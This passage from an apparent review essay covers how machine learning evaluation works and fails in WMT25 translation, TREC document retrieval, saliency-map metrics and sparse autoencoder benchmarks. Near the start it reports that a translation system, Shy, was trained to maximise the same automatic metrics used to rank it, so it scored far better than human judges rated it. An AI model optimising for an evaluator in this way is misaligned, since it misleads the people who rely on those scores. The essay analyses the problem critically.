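| Icelandic | 63.2 | 5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.6 | 1.8 |
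| Japanese | 79.9 | 8–12 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.8 | 2.5 |
| Russian | 80.2 | 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4 | 4.4 |
| Chinese | 88.2 | 2–4 | Algharb | 88.4 | 4.2 |

A range of ranks means that the systems within it could not be ordered from the judges' scores, and the human translation is ranked as one of the entrants.

Kocmi and colleagues suggest that Shy scored so well on the automatic metrics because of how it was trained. Its developers had rewarded it for high scores from a larger version of one of the five metrics and from a language-model judge much like two of the others. When the organisers published their preliminary ranking, before the human results, they warned that some teams had optimised their systems for the metrics in use and that human scores would replace the automatic ones.

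The Egyptian Arabic result probably has a further cause. Systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, when the task called for the Egyptian dialect, and a metric that isn't given the target variety will miss this. The individual scores in the preliminary ranking fit this explanation: all three neural metrics scored Shy's translations above GPT-4.1's, while both language-model judges, whose instructions named the target language, scored GPT-4.1's higher. One of those judges was GPT-4.1 itself, so its score is weaker evidence. Averaging the five scores did not correct the error, because three of them shared it.

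The metrics still had some value. Shy has only 7 billion parameters, yet people rated it the best of the small, openly available systems in 10 language pairs. In English to Korean, their ratings did not clearly separate it from Gemini or the human translation. Its developers' reliance on the metrics seems to have exaggerated Shy's quality more than it reduced it.

### How good the human check is

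Human judgement also has construct validity problems. At WMT25, the correlation between annotators who scored the same texts ranged from 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic to 0.17 for Maasai, and was 0.23 for Chinese. In Maasai, the best system scored 9.8 out of 100 and the professional human translation scored 9.6, so either the human translation was very poor or the scores mean very little.

A translation researcher found that annotators of the Serbian translations had marked correct passages as errors and missed non-existent words. Some had penalised whole passages for being in Latin script instead of Cyrillic. The researcher rescored 40 documents for nine of the translations. Gemini still ranked first, but Claude and a commercial online service did notably worse than in the official results. The top of the ranking therefore looks more reliable than the middle.

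*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that WMT's human scores could not separate seven of the eight systems it sampled. When new annotators applied the same scoring method, their scores divided the eight systems into six groups, so the results depend heavily on how carefully people apply the method. However, a finer ranking is not necessarily more accurate, and different ways of collecting human judgements put the systems in different orders.

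Which metric wins the yearly test also depends on which systems happen to take part. The expert annotators penalise two kinds of error: errors of adequacy, where the meaning is wrong, and errors of fluency, where the language is clumsy. Suppose three systems have adequacy penalties of 2, 6 and 10 and fluency penalties of 3, 2 and 1. Their totals are 5, 8 and 11, so the human ranking follows adequacy, and a metric that measures only fluency gets every pair wrong. With adequacy penalties of 4, 5 and 6 and fluency penalties of 9, 5 and 1, the totals are 13, 10 and 7, and the same metric gets every pair right. Shayegh and Kazemi describe the balance with one number:

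β = variance of adequacy / (variance of adequacy + variance of fluency)

β is 0.94 for the first set of systems and 0.06 for the second. Its actual value differs substantially between WMT datasets, and nobody chose it. Shayegh and Kazemi propose weighting the systems unequally so that β equals a value the organisers choose. The value of β matters beyond the competition because researchers adopt the winning metrics and then build systems that score well on them.

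Outside WMT, human evaluation is still far from routine. In *Pearmut*, Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) reviewed 82 translation papers from the main conferences of 2025 and found that 55, about two thirds, reported no human evaluation, down from more than 90% of the 769 papers. They blame the lack of human evaluation partly on awkward software, and their tool of the same name is meant to make it as easy to run as an automatic metric.

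The WMT26 translation task also used Pearmut. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of translation models, cites the task's findings paper, which is subtitled *Contrastive dynamic human evaluation at scale*. In a contrastive evaluation, annotators see several systems' translations of the same text side by side. In a dynamic evaluation, they spend more time on the systems that are doing best so far, where extra evidence helps the ranking most.

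## Document retrieval: shared test collections without lasting gains

Document retrieval, the task behind every search engine, is ranking a collection of documents so that the ones relevant to a query come first. Since the early 1990s, researchers have had shared data, standard metrics and impartial evaluation, and they could rarely publish a new method without showing that it beat a baseline. Retrieval therefore had a forcing function, like machine translation. Yet two surveys, published ten years apart, found that the scores in retrieval papers had hardly risen.

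### How a ranking gets its score

NIST evaluates retrieval systems every year at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). It supplies the documents and a list of topics, each describing something a user might want to know. Nobody can read a whole collection for every topic, so NIST pools the top documents from each team's ranking and removes the duplicates. An assessor, often a retired intelligence analyst, then marks each document in the pool as relevant or not, without knowing which system found it. Unjudged documents count as not relevant.

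The marks are opinions, so assessors can disagree. On a topic about attacks by black bears, one assessor may accept an article about a grizzly that another would reject. Lin, Nogueira and Yates (2020) report in *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* that a system's score often changes quite a bit with the assessor, but the order of the systems usually stays much the same. As with ImageNet, comparisons between systems are more reliable than their scores.

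The most common score for this task is average precision (AP):

precision at rank k = relevant documents among the first k / k

average precision = sum of the precisions at the rank of each relevant document found / all relevant documents in the collection

Suppose a collection has four documents relevant to a topic, and a system returns these five:

| Rank | Relevant? | Precision at this rank |
|---|---|---|
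| 1 | yes | 1/1 |
| 2 | no | not counted |
| 3 | yes | 2/3 |
| 4 | no | not counted |
| 5 | yes | 3/5 |

The three precisions add up to 2.267. The system missed the fourth relevant document, which contributes zero, so AP is 2.267/4, or 0.567. Researchers average AP over all topics and call a difference of 0.01 a point.

Now suppose the document at rank 2 was relevant, but no assessor saw it because no earlier system had found it. With the correct label, AP would be (1 + 1 + 1 + 4/5)/5, or 0.76. An old collection can therefore undervalue a new method because it finds relevant documents that older methods missed. Lin and colleagues warn that this could lead researchers to give up on promising ideas. To reduce the risk, TREC encourages entries in which people search by hand, because people do more than match keywords.

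### A decade of published gains

*Relative Significance is Insufficient* (Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, 2009) tabulated the scores in 108 papers published at two leading conferences between 1998 and 2008. For each paper, it plotted the scores of the baseline and the new method. It found no upward trend on ad hoc search, the ordinary task of ranking documents for a new query. Many results from 2008 were below the median TREC entry of a decade earlier. A paper's final score depended more on its baseline score than on its year of publication.

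Terrier, a search system that researchers could download for free, scored higher than most of these papers' results. On the collection from the seventh TREC, it scored 0.248, better than all but four of the results published since Terrier's release in 2005.

The papers also had less test data in common than it appeared. The survey covered 11 base collections, but the 108 papers used 83 different versions of them, because researchers selected or combined topics and documents as they liked. Gains on different versions are hard to compare.

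Scores did rise over the years on one task, the 2003 web topic distillation task, in which a system has to find the main pages of good websites on a broad subject. The task was much newer than ad hoc search, so its first entries may have left more room for improvement. Whatever the reason, papers at the same conferences reported rising scores on this TREC task and flat scores on another.

*Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009), the full version of the survey, stresses that the baselines were weak, with many scoring below the median of the original TREC entries. Even a statistically significant gain over such a baseline gives little evidence about how to improve the best system.

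Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016), in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, found that people had drawn too strong a conclusion from the survey's graphs. The best TREC entries commonly used a long description of what the user wanted, whereas many later papers used only the topic's short title, which gives a system less information. When Kharazmi and colleagues compared only title-only results, papers had beaten the best TREC score more than once on every collection, and on two collections most papers had beaten it. Retrieval therefore did improve somewhat in that decade, but they also confirmed that many papers used weak baselines.

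Part of the problem was that the field had benchmarks but no leaderboards. NIST recorded the best score in each year's evaluation, but few later authors or reviewers looked it up. Researchers in music retrieval, by contrast, listed the best score on every collection. They noticed when scores on some tasks stopped improving, and they moved on to new tasks.

*The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (Lin, 2018) draws a similar contrast with language processing, where researchers customarily copy the results table from the best previous paper and add a row. Copying scores caused errors in machine translation, but it showed readers the strongest earlier result. In retrieval, researchers chose their own comparisons. The common task framework worked within each TREC round, when NIST scored all the teams together, but broke down afterwards, when researchers scored their own systems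 on the old collections.

### The same survey ten years later

Jimmy Lin, a retrieval researcher at the University of Waterloo, was worried about neural networks in particular. He compared the results of two recent papers on neural ranking with those of a carefully tuned standard method, which combines BM25 and RM3. BM25 scores a document by how often it contains the words of the query, giving more weight to rare words. RM3 then takes the top documents from that search, adds their characteristic words to the query and searches again. For example, a query about bear attacks might gain the word "grizzly".

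The better of the two neural papers reported an average precision of 0.2971, and tuned RM3 scored 0.2973. The other paper's best model scored 0.272, compared with 0.299 for RM3. Lin suspects that researchers tune their baselines less carefully than their own methods, because a strong baseline makes the improvement smaller. Interpretability researchers have since found simple baselines that beat sparse autoencoders.

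Two papers can't show that a whole field has this problem, so Lin and three colleagues repeated the survey on a single collection, Robust04, from a TREC evaluation in 2004. *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (Yang, Lu et al., 2019) gathered 109 papers that reported AP on Robust04. The median title-only entry in the 2004 evaluation had scored 0.258 and the best entry 0.333.

In 36 of the papers, the baseline was below that median, and in 25 even the best result was below it. In 65 papers, or 60%, the best result was below RM3 with its default settings. Only 6 papers beat the best system of 2004. The highest AP, 0.3686, was reported in 2009, and no later paper had come close.

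Some of the 109 papers had other aims, such as making search faster, so a low score isn't always a failure. But the neural papers did no better than the rest. Of the 18 in the survey, 12 had best results below those of RM3 with default settings.

### Adding a gain to a stronger system

Low baselines would matter less if the gains were additive, because the field could then collect improvements one by one. Yang and colleagues tested this with five neural ranking models, which they applied to the documents that tuned RM3 had found. The final score of each document was a weighted mixture:

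score = α × network's score + (1 − α) × RM3's score

One of the five, DRMM, had been tested on Robust04 in its original paper, so we can compare its gain over a weak baseline with its gain over a strong one. For each query word, DRMM builds a histogram of the similarities between that word and the document's words, then computes the document's relevance from these histograms.

| Baseline | AP before | AP with DRMM | Gain |
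|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, from the original paper | 0.255 | 0.279 | 0.024 |
| Tuned BM25 with RM3 | 0.3033 | 0.3152 | 0.0119 |

If the gain were additive, the second system would have reached 0.3033 + 0.024, or about 0.327. It reached 0.3152, so it improved by about half that much. The improvement was statistically significant, and the score beat 98 of the 109 papers but was still below the best entry of 2004.

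The baseline is not the only reason half the gain disappeared. Yang and colleagues used a different implementation of DRMM, from an open-source toolkit called MatchZoo, and mixed its scores with RM3's in a way they designed themselves. The choice of metric also matters. On nDCG@20, which scores only the first 20 results and gives more credit for higher positions, DRMM's gain was larger over the strong baseline (0.020) than in the original paper (0.013). The extra words from RM3 may already have made some of the improvements DRMM would have made further down the ranking, while DRMM still improved the order at the top.

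The other four networks changed AP by between −0.004 and +0.002, and none of the changes was significant. A network could make the ranking worse because the researchers chose α on one set of topics and tested it on another. Yang and colleagues concede that their findings apply only to the MatchZoo implementations, but Lin and colleagues report that a later study with completely different implementations also found that most neural models failed to beat the keyword baseline.

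DRMM may have done better than the others because training data was scarce. It relies largely on matching words, while three of the others mainly try to match meanings and the fourth does both. Robust04 has relevance judgements for only 249 topics, which may be too few for a network to learn which words mean the same thing.

### When the new method needs tuning too

Kharazmi and colleagues had reached a more pessimistic conclusion about additivity on a related task, search result diversification. Someone who types "jaguar" may want the car or the animal, and a diversification method reorders the results so that the first page covers both. Kharazmi and colleagues applied such methods to 71 rankings that teams had submitted to TREC. The best methods improved nearly all the weak rankings but almost none of the strong ones, and some other methods made strong rankings significantly worse.

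Akcay, Altingovde and colleagues (2017), in *On the Additivity and Weak Baselines for Search Result Diversification Research*, repeated the experiment and disagreed. The method they examined most closely, xQuAD, has a setting λ that balances a document's relevance to the query against how much it adds to the variety of the results:

score = (1 − λ) × relevance + λ × diversity

Kharazmi and colleagues had used λ = 0.9 for every ranking. Akcay and colleagues first did the same, then tuned λ separately for each ranking, using some topics to choose it and the rest to test it. The table shows how many rankings xQuAD significantly improved, as measured by α-nDCG, a metric that rewards relevance and variety.

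| Original rankings | Kharazmi and colleagues, λ = 0.9 | Akcay and colleagues, λ = 0.9 | Akcay and colleagues, λ tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 18 of 19 | 17 of 19 | 19 of 19 |
| Medium | 25 of 42 | 33 of 42 | 36 of 42 |
| Strong | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The second cause they found was that Kharazmi and colleagues had recomputed each document's relevance with BM25 instead of using the original system's scores. For a strong system, this discarded much of the information that made its ranking good. When Akcay and colleagues did the same, xQuAD improved only 3 of the 10 strong rankings, even with a tuned λ.

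A new method can therefore appear to add nothing to a strong system because nobody has tuned it for that system, just as it can look impressive against an untuned baseline. The evidence is limited to ten strong rankings, and on another metric tuning raised the number of improvements only from 1 of 8 to 3 of 8. The methods also had access to TREC's list of what each query might mean, which an ordinary search engine lacks. The objection applies less to the Robust04 experiment, where Yang and colleagues had tuned each network and its weight α on top of the strong baseline. Akcay and colleagues still recommend strong baselines wherever they are available.

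### What pretrained language models changed

In October 2018 Google introduced BERT, a language model trained on large amounts of ordinary text. Researchers could adapt it to a specific task with far less data. Three months later, two researchers used it to rank passages on MS MARCO, a collection of real queries to Microsoft's search engine with a public leaderboard. Systems are ranked by mean reciprocal rank, the average over all queries of a score that is 1 if the first relevant passage comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on, with zero if none appears in the top ten. BM25 scored 0.165 on the test set. The best system on 2 January 2019 scored 0.281, and five days later BERT scored 0.359. At least two other teams confirmed BERT's effectiveness within weeks.

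Scores on Robust04 rose as well. Yang and colleagues cite an nDCG@20 of 0.5381 for CEDR, a ranking model built on BERT, compared with 0.4718 for their own best combination of DRMM and RM3. The gap is approximate because the experiments may have divided the topics differently, but it is several times DRMM's gain over either baseline. Lin withdrew his criticism in *The neural hype, justified!* (2021), an essay for the December 2019 issue of the journal that printed his original complaint.

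The jump also helps to explain the decades of flat scores before it. BERT models scored far higher on Robust04 using judgements made in 2004, so the collection could show a large improvement. Neither a ceiling on scores nor a bias against new methods can therefore explain most of the stagnation on that collection. Some researchers had suspected that inconsistent assessors imposed such a ceiling, and Kharazmi and colleagues cite a small study with some support for this.

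As in machine translation, the breakthrough came largely from outside the field. Retrieval's benchmarks helped researchers recognise BERT's value within days, and MS MARCO supplied far more training data than the older collections had, but the benchmarks did not produce the idea of pretraining on ordinary text.

The gains also seem to have reached users, though the evidence comes from companies describing their own products. In 2019, Google reported that BERT had improved its search results, and Microsoft credited large models of the same type with its biggest quality improvements of the past year. Better test scores alone would not establish a benefit to users, because Lin and colleagues cite experiments in which people given a higher-scoring search system did not necessarily do better at the tasks they were searching for.

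Retrieval research had produced methods that stayed in use even while its scores did not improve. Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, acknowledged in 2008 that early web search had used standard algorithms based on TREC research. BM25 dates from the 1990s and RM3 from 2004, and both were still the baselines that new methods had to beat in 2019. Many BERT systems still used BM25 keyword search to find candidate documents, which the neural network then ranked.

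## Saliency maps: many metrics that disagree

A saliency map scores each part of an input, such as a pixel of a photograph or a word of a sentence, by how much it mattered to a network's output. Researchers have published metrics for the quality of these maps since at least 2015. Unlike machine translation researchers, they can't check their metrics against human judgement, because nobody can tell by looking at a photograph which pixels a network used.

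The simplest kind of map is the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if one changed a pixel slightly. Even for a model that anyone can read, the correct map depends on what one wants to know. Take this one:

output = 3 × a + 0.5 × b

If a is 0.1 and b is 2, the output is 1.3. The gradient is 3 for a and 0.5 for b, so a looks six times as important. Another common method multiplies the gradient by the input, which gives 0.3 for a and 1.0 for b, so b looks more important. Both calculations are right, because a small change to a would move the output more than the same change to b, but b contributed more of the 1.3.

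For a real network, nobody has an independent answer to either question, since saliency methods exist to estimate which inputs matter. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues tried to create ground truth by generating images from rules in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019). This worked only with very simple models, and the results did not resemble those from more complex ones.

### Three kinds of evaluation

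Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that evaluation in the field largely amounted to "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three more rigorous kinds of evaluation.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation in the job it is meant for. For example, researchers might compare the diagnoses of doctors who use the explanation with those of doctors who use a colleague's explanation. Human-grounded evaluation gives ordinary people a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output from an input and an explanation. Functionally-grounded evaluation replaces human subjects with a proxy metric, such as how few features an explanation uses.

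Doshi-Velez and Kim thought proxies were most appropriate after experiments with people had validated them, or while a method was still immature. The best-known saliency tests are proxies of this kind, since a computer can run them without human subjects.

### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) started from the modest requirement that a map explaining a network should change when the network loses what it has learned. In their main test, they computed a map for a trained network, then replaced its weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output and continuing until the whole network was random. After each replacement, they computed a new map and measured how similar it was to the original.

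In their second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of the wrong labels. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

The gradient passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which marks the broad regions that most affect the score of a class. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it works back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even after every layer was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without using a network. A map of a bird can therefore look convincing because it shows the bird's outline, regardless of how the network used that outline.

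Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. After Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of layers, the bird was still visible in the map, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when they kept the plus and minus signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost at once. Whether the method passes therefore depends on how one measures similarity between maps.

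Passing is weak evidence because it shows only that a map depends on the network, and such a map could still mark the wrong pixels.

### Removing pixels and retraining

An obvious way to test a saliency map is to delete the pixels it marks as important and see whether the network's accuracy falls. But a network may fail on a damaged image simply because it has never seen one like it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how serious this problem is in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to about 0.5%. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information had survived the deletion.

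They called their benchmark ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It works as follows:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

A lower accuracy is better, because it means that the map found pixels the new network could not do without. Hooker and colleagues used random pixels and an edge detector as baselines, and averaged five networks for each result. These are the ImageNet accuracies with 90% of the pixels removed:

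| How the pixels were chosen | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
| Gradient with SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% |
| Gradient with VarGrad | 10.41% |

The paper reports that all three basic methods did worse than random choice at every removal rate. In its table, however, with 10% removed, guided backpropagation did slightly better than random choice on all three image datasets, by 0.4 to 1.6 points.

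The last two rows look like a breakthrough. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad each compute a map for each of 15 noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared scores, and VarGrad takes their variance. Both greatly improved all three basic methods, so the gains appeared to be additive, unlike those in document retrieval.

As Hooker and colleagues discuss, ROAR scores a map using a different network from the one the map explains. If a photograph contains the same information in two places, the original network may have used one and the new network can learn to use the other. Accuracy then doesn't fall, even though the map correctly showed what the original network used.

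Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a bigger problem, which is that accuracy after retraining depends on how the removed pixels are arranged. They removed 90% of each image in a dataset of bird photographs, without using a network to choose the pixels. Accuracy after retraining was 62.0% when the removed pixels were scattered and 5.3% when they formed a single rectangle. A network can often reconstruct scattered pixels from their neighbours, but not a large missing block.

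A map can therefore get a better score merely by being blurry, since a blurry map removes pixels in clumps. Song and colleagues took existing maps and blurred them. The blurring used only the map, so

information about the network in the blurred map ≤ information about the network in the original map

Yet in the 2026 version of their paper, blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average score on ROAD, a later variant of the test, in 78 of 81. Some of the improvements were small. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also found that smoothing its maps improved their ROAR result.

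Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, whereas the other methods removed pixels all over the image. Some of the drop to about 10% may therefore come from the shape of the removed regions, which casts doubt on the breakthrough. But networks may also rely on whole objects, and ROAR alone can't separate these explanations.

ROAR also requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reports ROAR results only for CIFAR-10, because comparing eight methods on ImageNet would have taken too much retraining.

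### Metrics that reverse the order

Tomsett and colleagues examined cheaper metrics that leave the network as it is. One of them deletes pixels one at a time, starting with the most relevant according to the map, and averages the drop in the network's confidence:

score = sum of the drops after each deletion / (number of deletions + 1)

If confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 over three deletions, the drops are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the score is 1.5/4, or 0.375. A high score is good, unless the least relevant pixels are deleted first, when a low score is good.

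A good map should do well whether the most relevant or the least relevant pixels are deleted first. On a small network trained on CIFAR-10, these two versions of the test ranked the methods in opposite orders. Gradient times input and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, did best when the most relevant pixels were deleted first. An edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best when the least relevant were deleted first. These two give low scores to large areas of plain colour, which can be replaced with the average colour without losing much. Replacing deleted pixels with random colours instead also changed some of the rankings.

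Tomsett and colleagues then asked whether a metric ranks the methods in the same order from one image to the next. They used Krippendorff's α, a statistic from psychological testing:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

An α of 1 means the same ranking on every image, and 0 means a random ranking. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which was easy to rank. Tomsett and colleagues stress that they tested one network on one task, so they showed only that such metrics can be unreliable.

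Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, with 17 methods, 20 metrics and nine datasets. Eleven of the metrics are all meant to measure faithfulness, which is how accurately a map reflects the network's behaviour. On images, one method for transformers came first of 17 on three of these metrics and last on a fourth. A researcher could therefore make that method look like the best or the worst by reporting a single well-established metric.

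Still, for three of the methods, the metrics mostly agreed more than chance would predict. Rankings also tended to carry over between datasets and network designs, as on ImageNet, but not from flat images to three-dimensional data.

But agreement between metrics can be misleading too. Three metrics of complexity agreed almost perfectly on images, and all of them rated GradCAM's compact blobs as more complex than maps of scattered dots. These metrics treat each pixel separately and give the best scores to maps that mark the fewest pixels. Klein and colleagues doubt that people would agree with those ratings, and recommend new metrics or a return to user studies.

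They also tried VarGrad and SmoothGrad but, unlike Hooker and colleagues, found no substantial improvement in faithfulness. The gain these methods added on ROAR did not carry over to other metrics.

### Why the metrics disagree

One might hope that better engineering would make the metrics converge. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that it won't, because "faithful" leaves several choices open. They prove that three established criteria can each rank two explanations in the opposite order from the others. Two of these apply to an explanation that selects a few words of a text:

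sufficiency = score for the full text − score for the selected words alone (lower is better)

comprehensiveness = score for the full text − score for the text without the selected words (higher is better)

Suppose a model reads the film review "not good, dull" and gives a 0.95 probability that it is negative.

| Selected word | Probability from the word alone | Probability without the word | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
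|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| not | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

"Dull" scores highest on sufficiency because it is nearly enough by itself to produce the model's classification. "Not" scores highest on comprehensiveness because removing it leaves "good, dull", which the model can't classify clearly. Both calculations are correct. A circuit's necessity and sufficiency scores can conflict in the same way.

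Shanklin and colleagues think the choice of metric has to be justified by how the explanation will be used. They examine the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse someone a loan, which have to state the principal reasons for the refusal. The law and the purpose of the notice settle some of the choices in a bank's proposed procedure, but others remain open. If Shanklin and colleagues are right, a single leaderboard for saliency maps makes little sense, though one for a specific use might. I find this more convincing than the hope for a universal metric, because two methods can disagree even about a model as simple as 3 × a + 0.5 × b.

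### Practitioners and toolkits

People who use these methods at work find that the maps themselves also disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Twenty-two almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

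Krishna and colleagues measured how common such conflicts are. One of their measures is

feature agreement = features in both top-k lists / k

If one method's top three features are prior offences, age and sex, and another's are prior offences, length of stay and age, their agreement is 2/3. Stricter measures also require the same order. On news articles, fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words usually had the same rank under two methods. On images, the correlation between the pixel rankings of integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, so the rankings were practically unrelated. Two other methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, agreed closely when they scored whole regions of an image instead of pixels.

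In 86% of the responses about how to resolve a conflict, participants in a separate survey either described an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or admitted they had no answer.

Two toolkits from about the same time were built to standardise evaluation. *OpenXAI* (2022) offered datasets, ready-made methods and metrics, and gave this branch of interpretability public leaderboards. Quantus collected metrics in six groups: faithfulness, robustness, localisation, complexity, randomisation and axiomatic properties. Both let researchers calculate a metric with the same code, much as SacreBLEU did for translation. Researchers still build on Quantus, which now includes a new measure of explanation quality from *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025).

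Shared code doesn't show which metric to trust. This question is named in the title of *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) and is still unsettled. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) describes the variety of evaluation practices as a significant barrier to standard metrics. According to *XAI-Units* (2025), the metrics usually give only a rough idea of how methods compare, and none measures a method's absolute quality. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) advises researchers to use several different metrics and report where they disagree, which is close to what Tomsett and colleagues recommended seven years earlier.

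### Whether failed methods disappeared

A field without an agreed score could still make cumulative progress if its tests permanently ruled out bad methods. Guided backpropagation is the best candidate for a method ruled out this way. It failed the randomisation tests, and on ImageNet it was the worst of the basic methods under ROAR when 90% of the pixels were removed.

Guided backpropagation's elimination did not last. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the images. When the images contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation marked the right object and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network, so it passed the test, as did the plain gradient. Three years later, Klein and colleagues still counted it among the "evergreen" methods in 18 earlier evaluation studies,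 along with the gradient and integrated gradients, which had also done worse than a random choice of pixels under ROAR. Researchers may include an old method just for comparison, so these appearances don't show how many people still rely on it.

Researchers still use the randomisation test, though its verdicts have held up less well. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended it to networks that locate objects in a picture. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) each introduced a new kind of map and used the test to check that the map changed when the network's weights were randomised. Researchers have thus retained both the lesson that a plausible map may have little to do with the network and an easy way to check. In the 2024 and 2025 papers, however, researchers tested their own method and reported that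 it passed, and people who invent a method have little reason to publish a failure.

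## Sparse autoencoders and single neurons: how progress is scored

Unlike researchers working on saliency maps, those who build sparse autoencoders (SAEs) agreed on a way to compare their methods. From 2024 they published a series of new SAE designs, and most papers plotted the new design against earlier ones on the same two measurements. Scores rose steadily. In 2025 several groups tested whether SAEs with better scores were also more useful, and the results were mostly disappointing. In 2026 a researcher who had helped found this line of work argued that he and his colleagues had misunderstood the problem SAEs are meant to solve.

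Many neurons, the individual units of a network, respond to things that seem unrelated. One neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call this polysemanticity. Their leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each concept.

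The essay *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives an example in which neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". A thousand neurons form 499,500 such pairs. The scheme fails when a cat sits on a chair, because all three neurons are then active and "bread" seems to be present too. It works only if few concepts are active at once, and SAEs rely on that assumption.

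### The trade-off curve

An SAE computes its features from a network's activations and then tries to rebuild the activations from those features:

features = ReLU(encoder × activations + bias)

reconstruction = decoder × features + bias

loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the features

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the encoder, the decoder and the biases to make the loss small, and the researcher sets λ, the weight on total feature strength in the loss. Suppose an SAE can reconstruct an activation using one feature of strength 4, with an error of 1, or three features of total strength 6, with an error of 0.2. At λ = 0.1 the losses are 1.4 and 0.8, so using three features gives the lower loss. At λ = 0.5 they are 3.0 and 3.2, so using one feature does.

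Each value of λ gives a different SAE, so researchers train several and plot them as a curve. One axis shows the average number of active features and the other shows how good the reconstruction is, often measured by putting it back into the language model:

loss recovered = (loss with activations set to zero − loss with the reconstruction) / (loss with activations set to zero − original loss)

If the model's loss is 2.0 normally, 2.2 with the reconstruction and 7.0 with zeros, the SAE recovers 4.8/5.0, or 96%. Researchers had an informal leaderboard, on which a new design beat an old one if its curve showed a better reconstruction for the same number of features.

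The competition did solve engineering problems. The original loss penalizes a feature's strength, so an SAE makes every feature weaker than it should be. If the right strength is s, the loss is lowest at s − λ/2. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) fixed this in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* by separating the decision to use a feature from the estimate of its strength. Their SAEs needed about half as many active features for a comparable reconstruction. OpenAI researchers soon proposed keeping only the k strongest features. Within months, Google DeepMind introduced JumpReLU, which uses a learned threshold for each feature and reconstructed activations better than both earlier designs.

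An SAE can score a high percentage on this scale and still make the model much worse at predicting text. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

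The sparsity term can also reward bad features. Suppose one feature stands for words beginning with S and another for the word "snake". Both should be active on "snake", but the SAE can activate one fewer feature if the "snake" feature also carries the information about the first letter. The S feature then stops activating on "snake" and on other common words, so its label is wrong in ways that a reader can't predict. This effect, called absorption, improves the SAE's position on the curve but makes the explanation worse.

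Researchers also trained SAEs on networks with random weights, a check similar to the randomisation test for saliency maps. They often could not tell from the usual summary metrics whether an SAE had found anything the network had learned.

### Four tests of usefulness

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) built *SAEBench* to test whether the curve predicted anything else. They trained more than 200 SAEs of eight designs and scored them on eight measures, including absorption, how well a few features can identify a concept, and whether switching features off removes dangerous knowledge from a model. Gains on the proxy metrics did not reliably carry over to the other measures.

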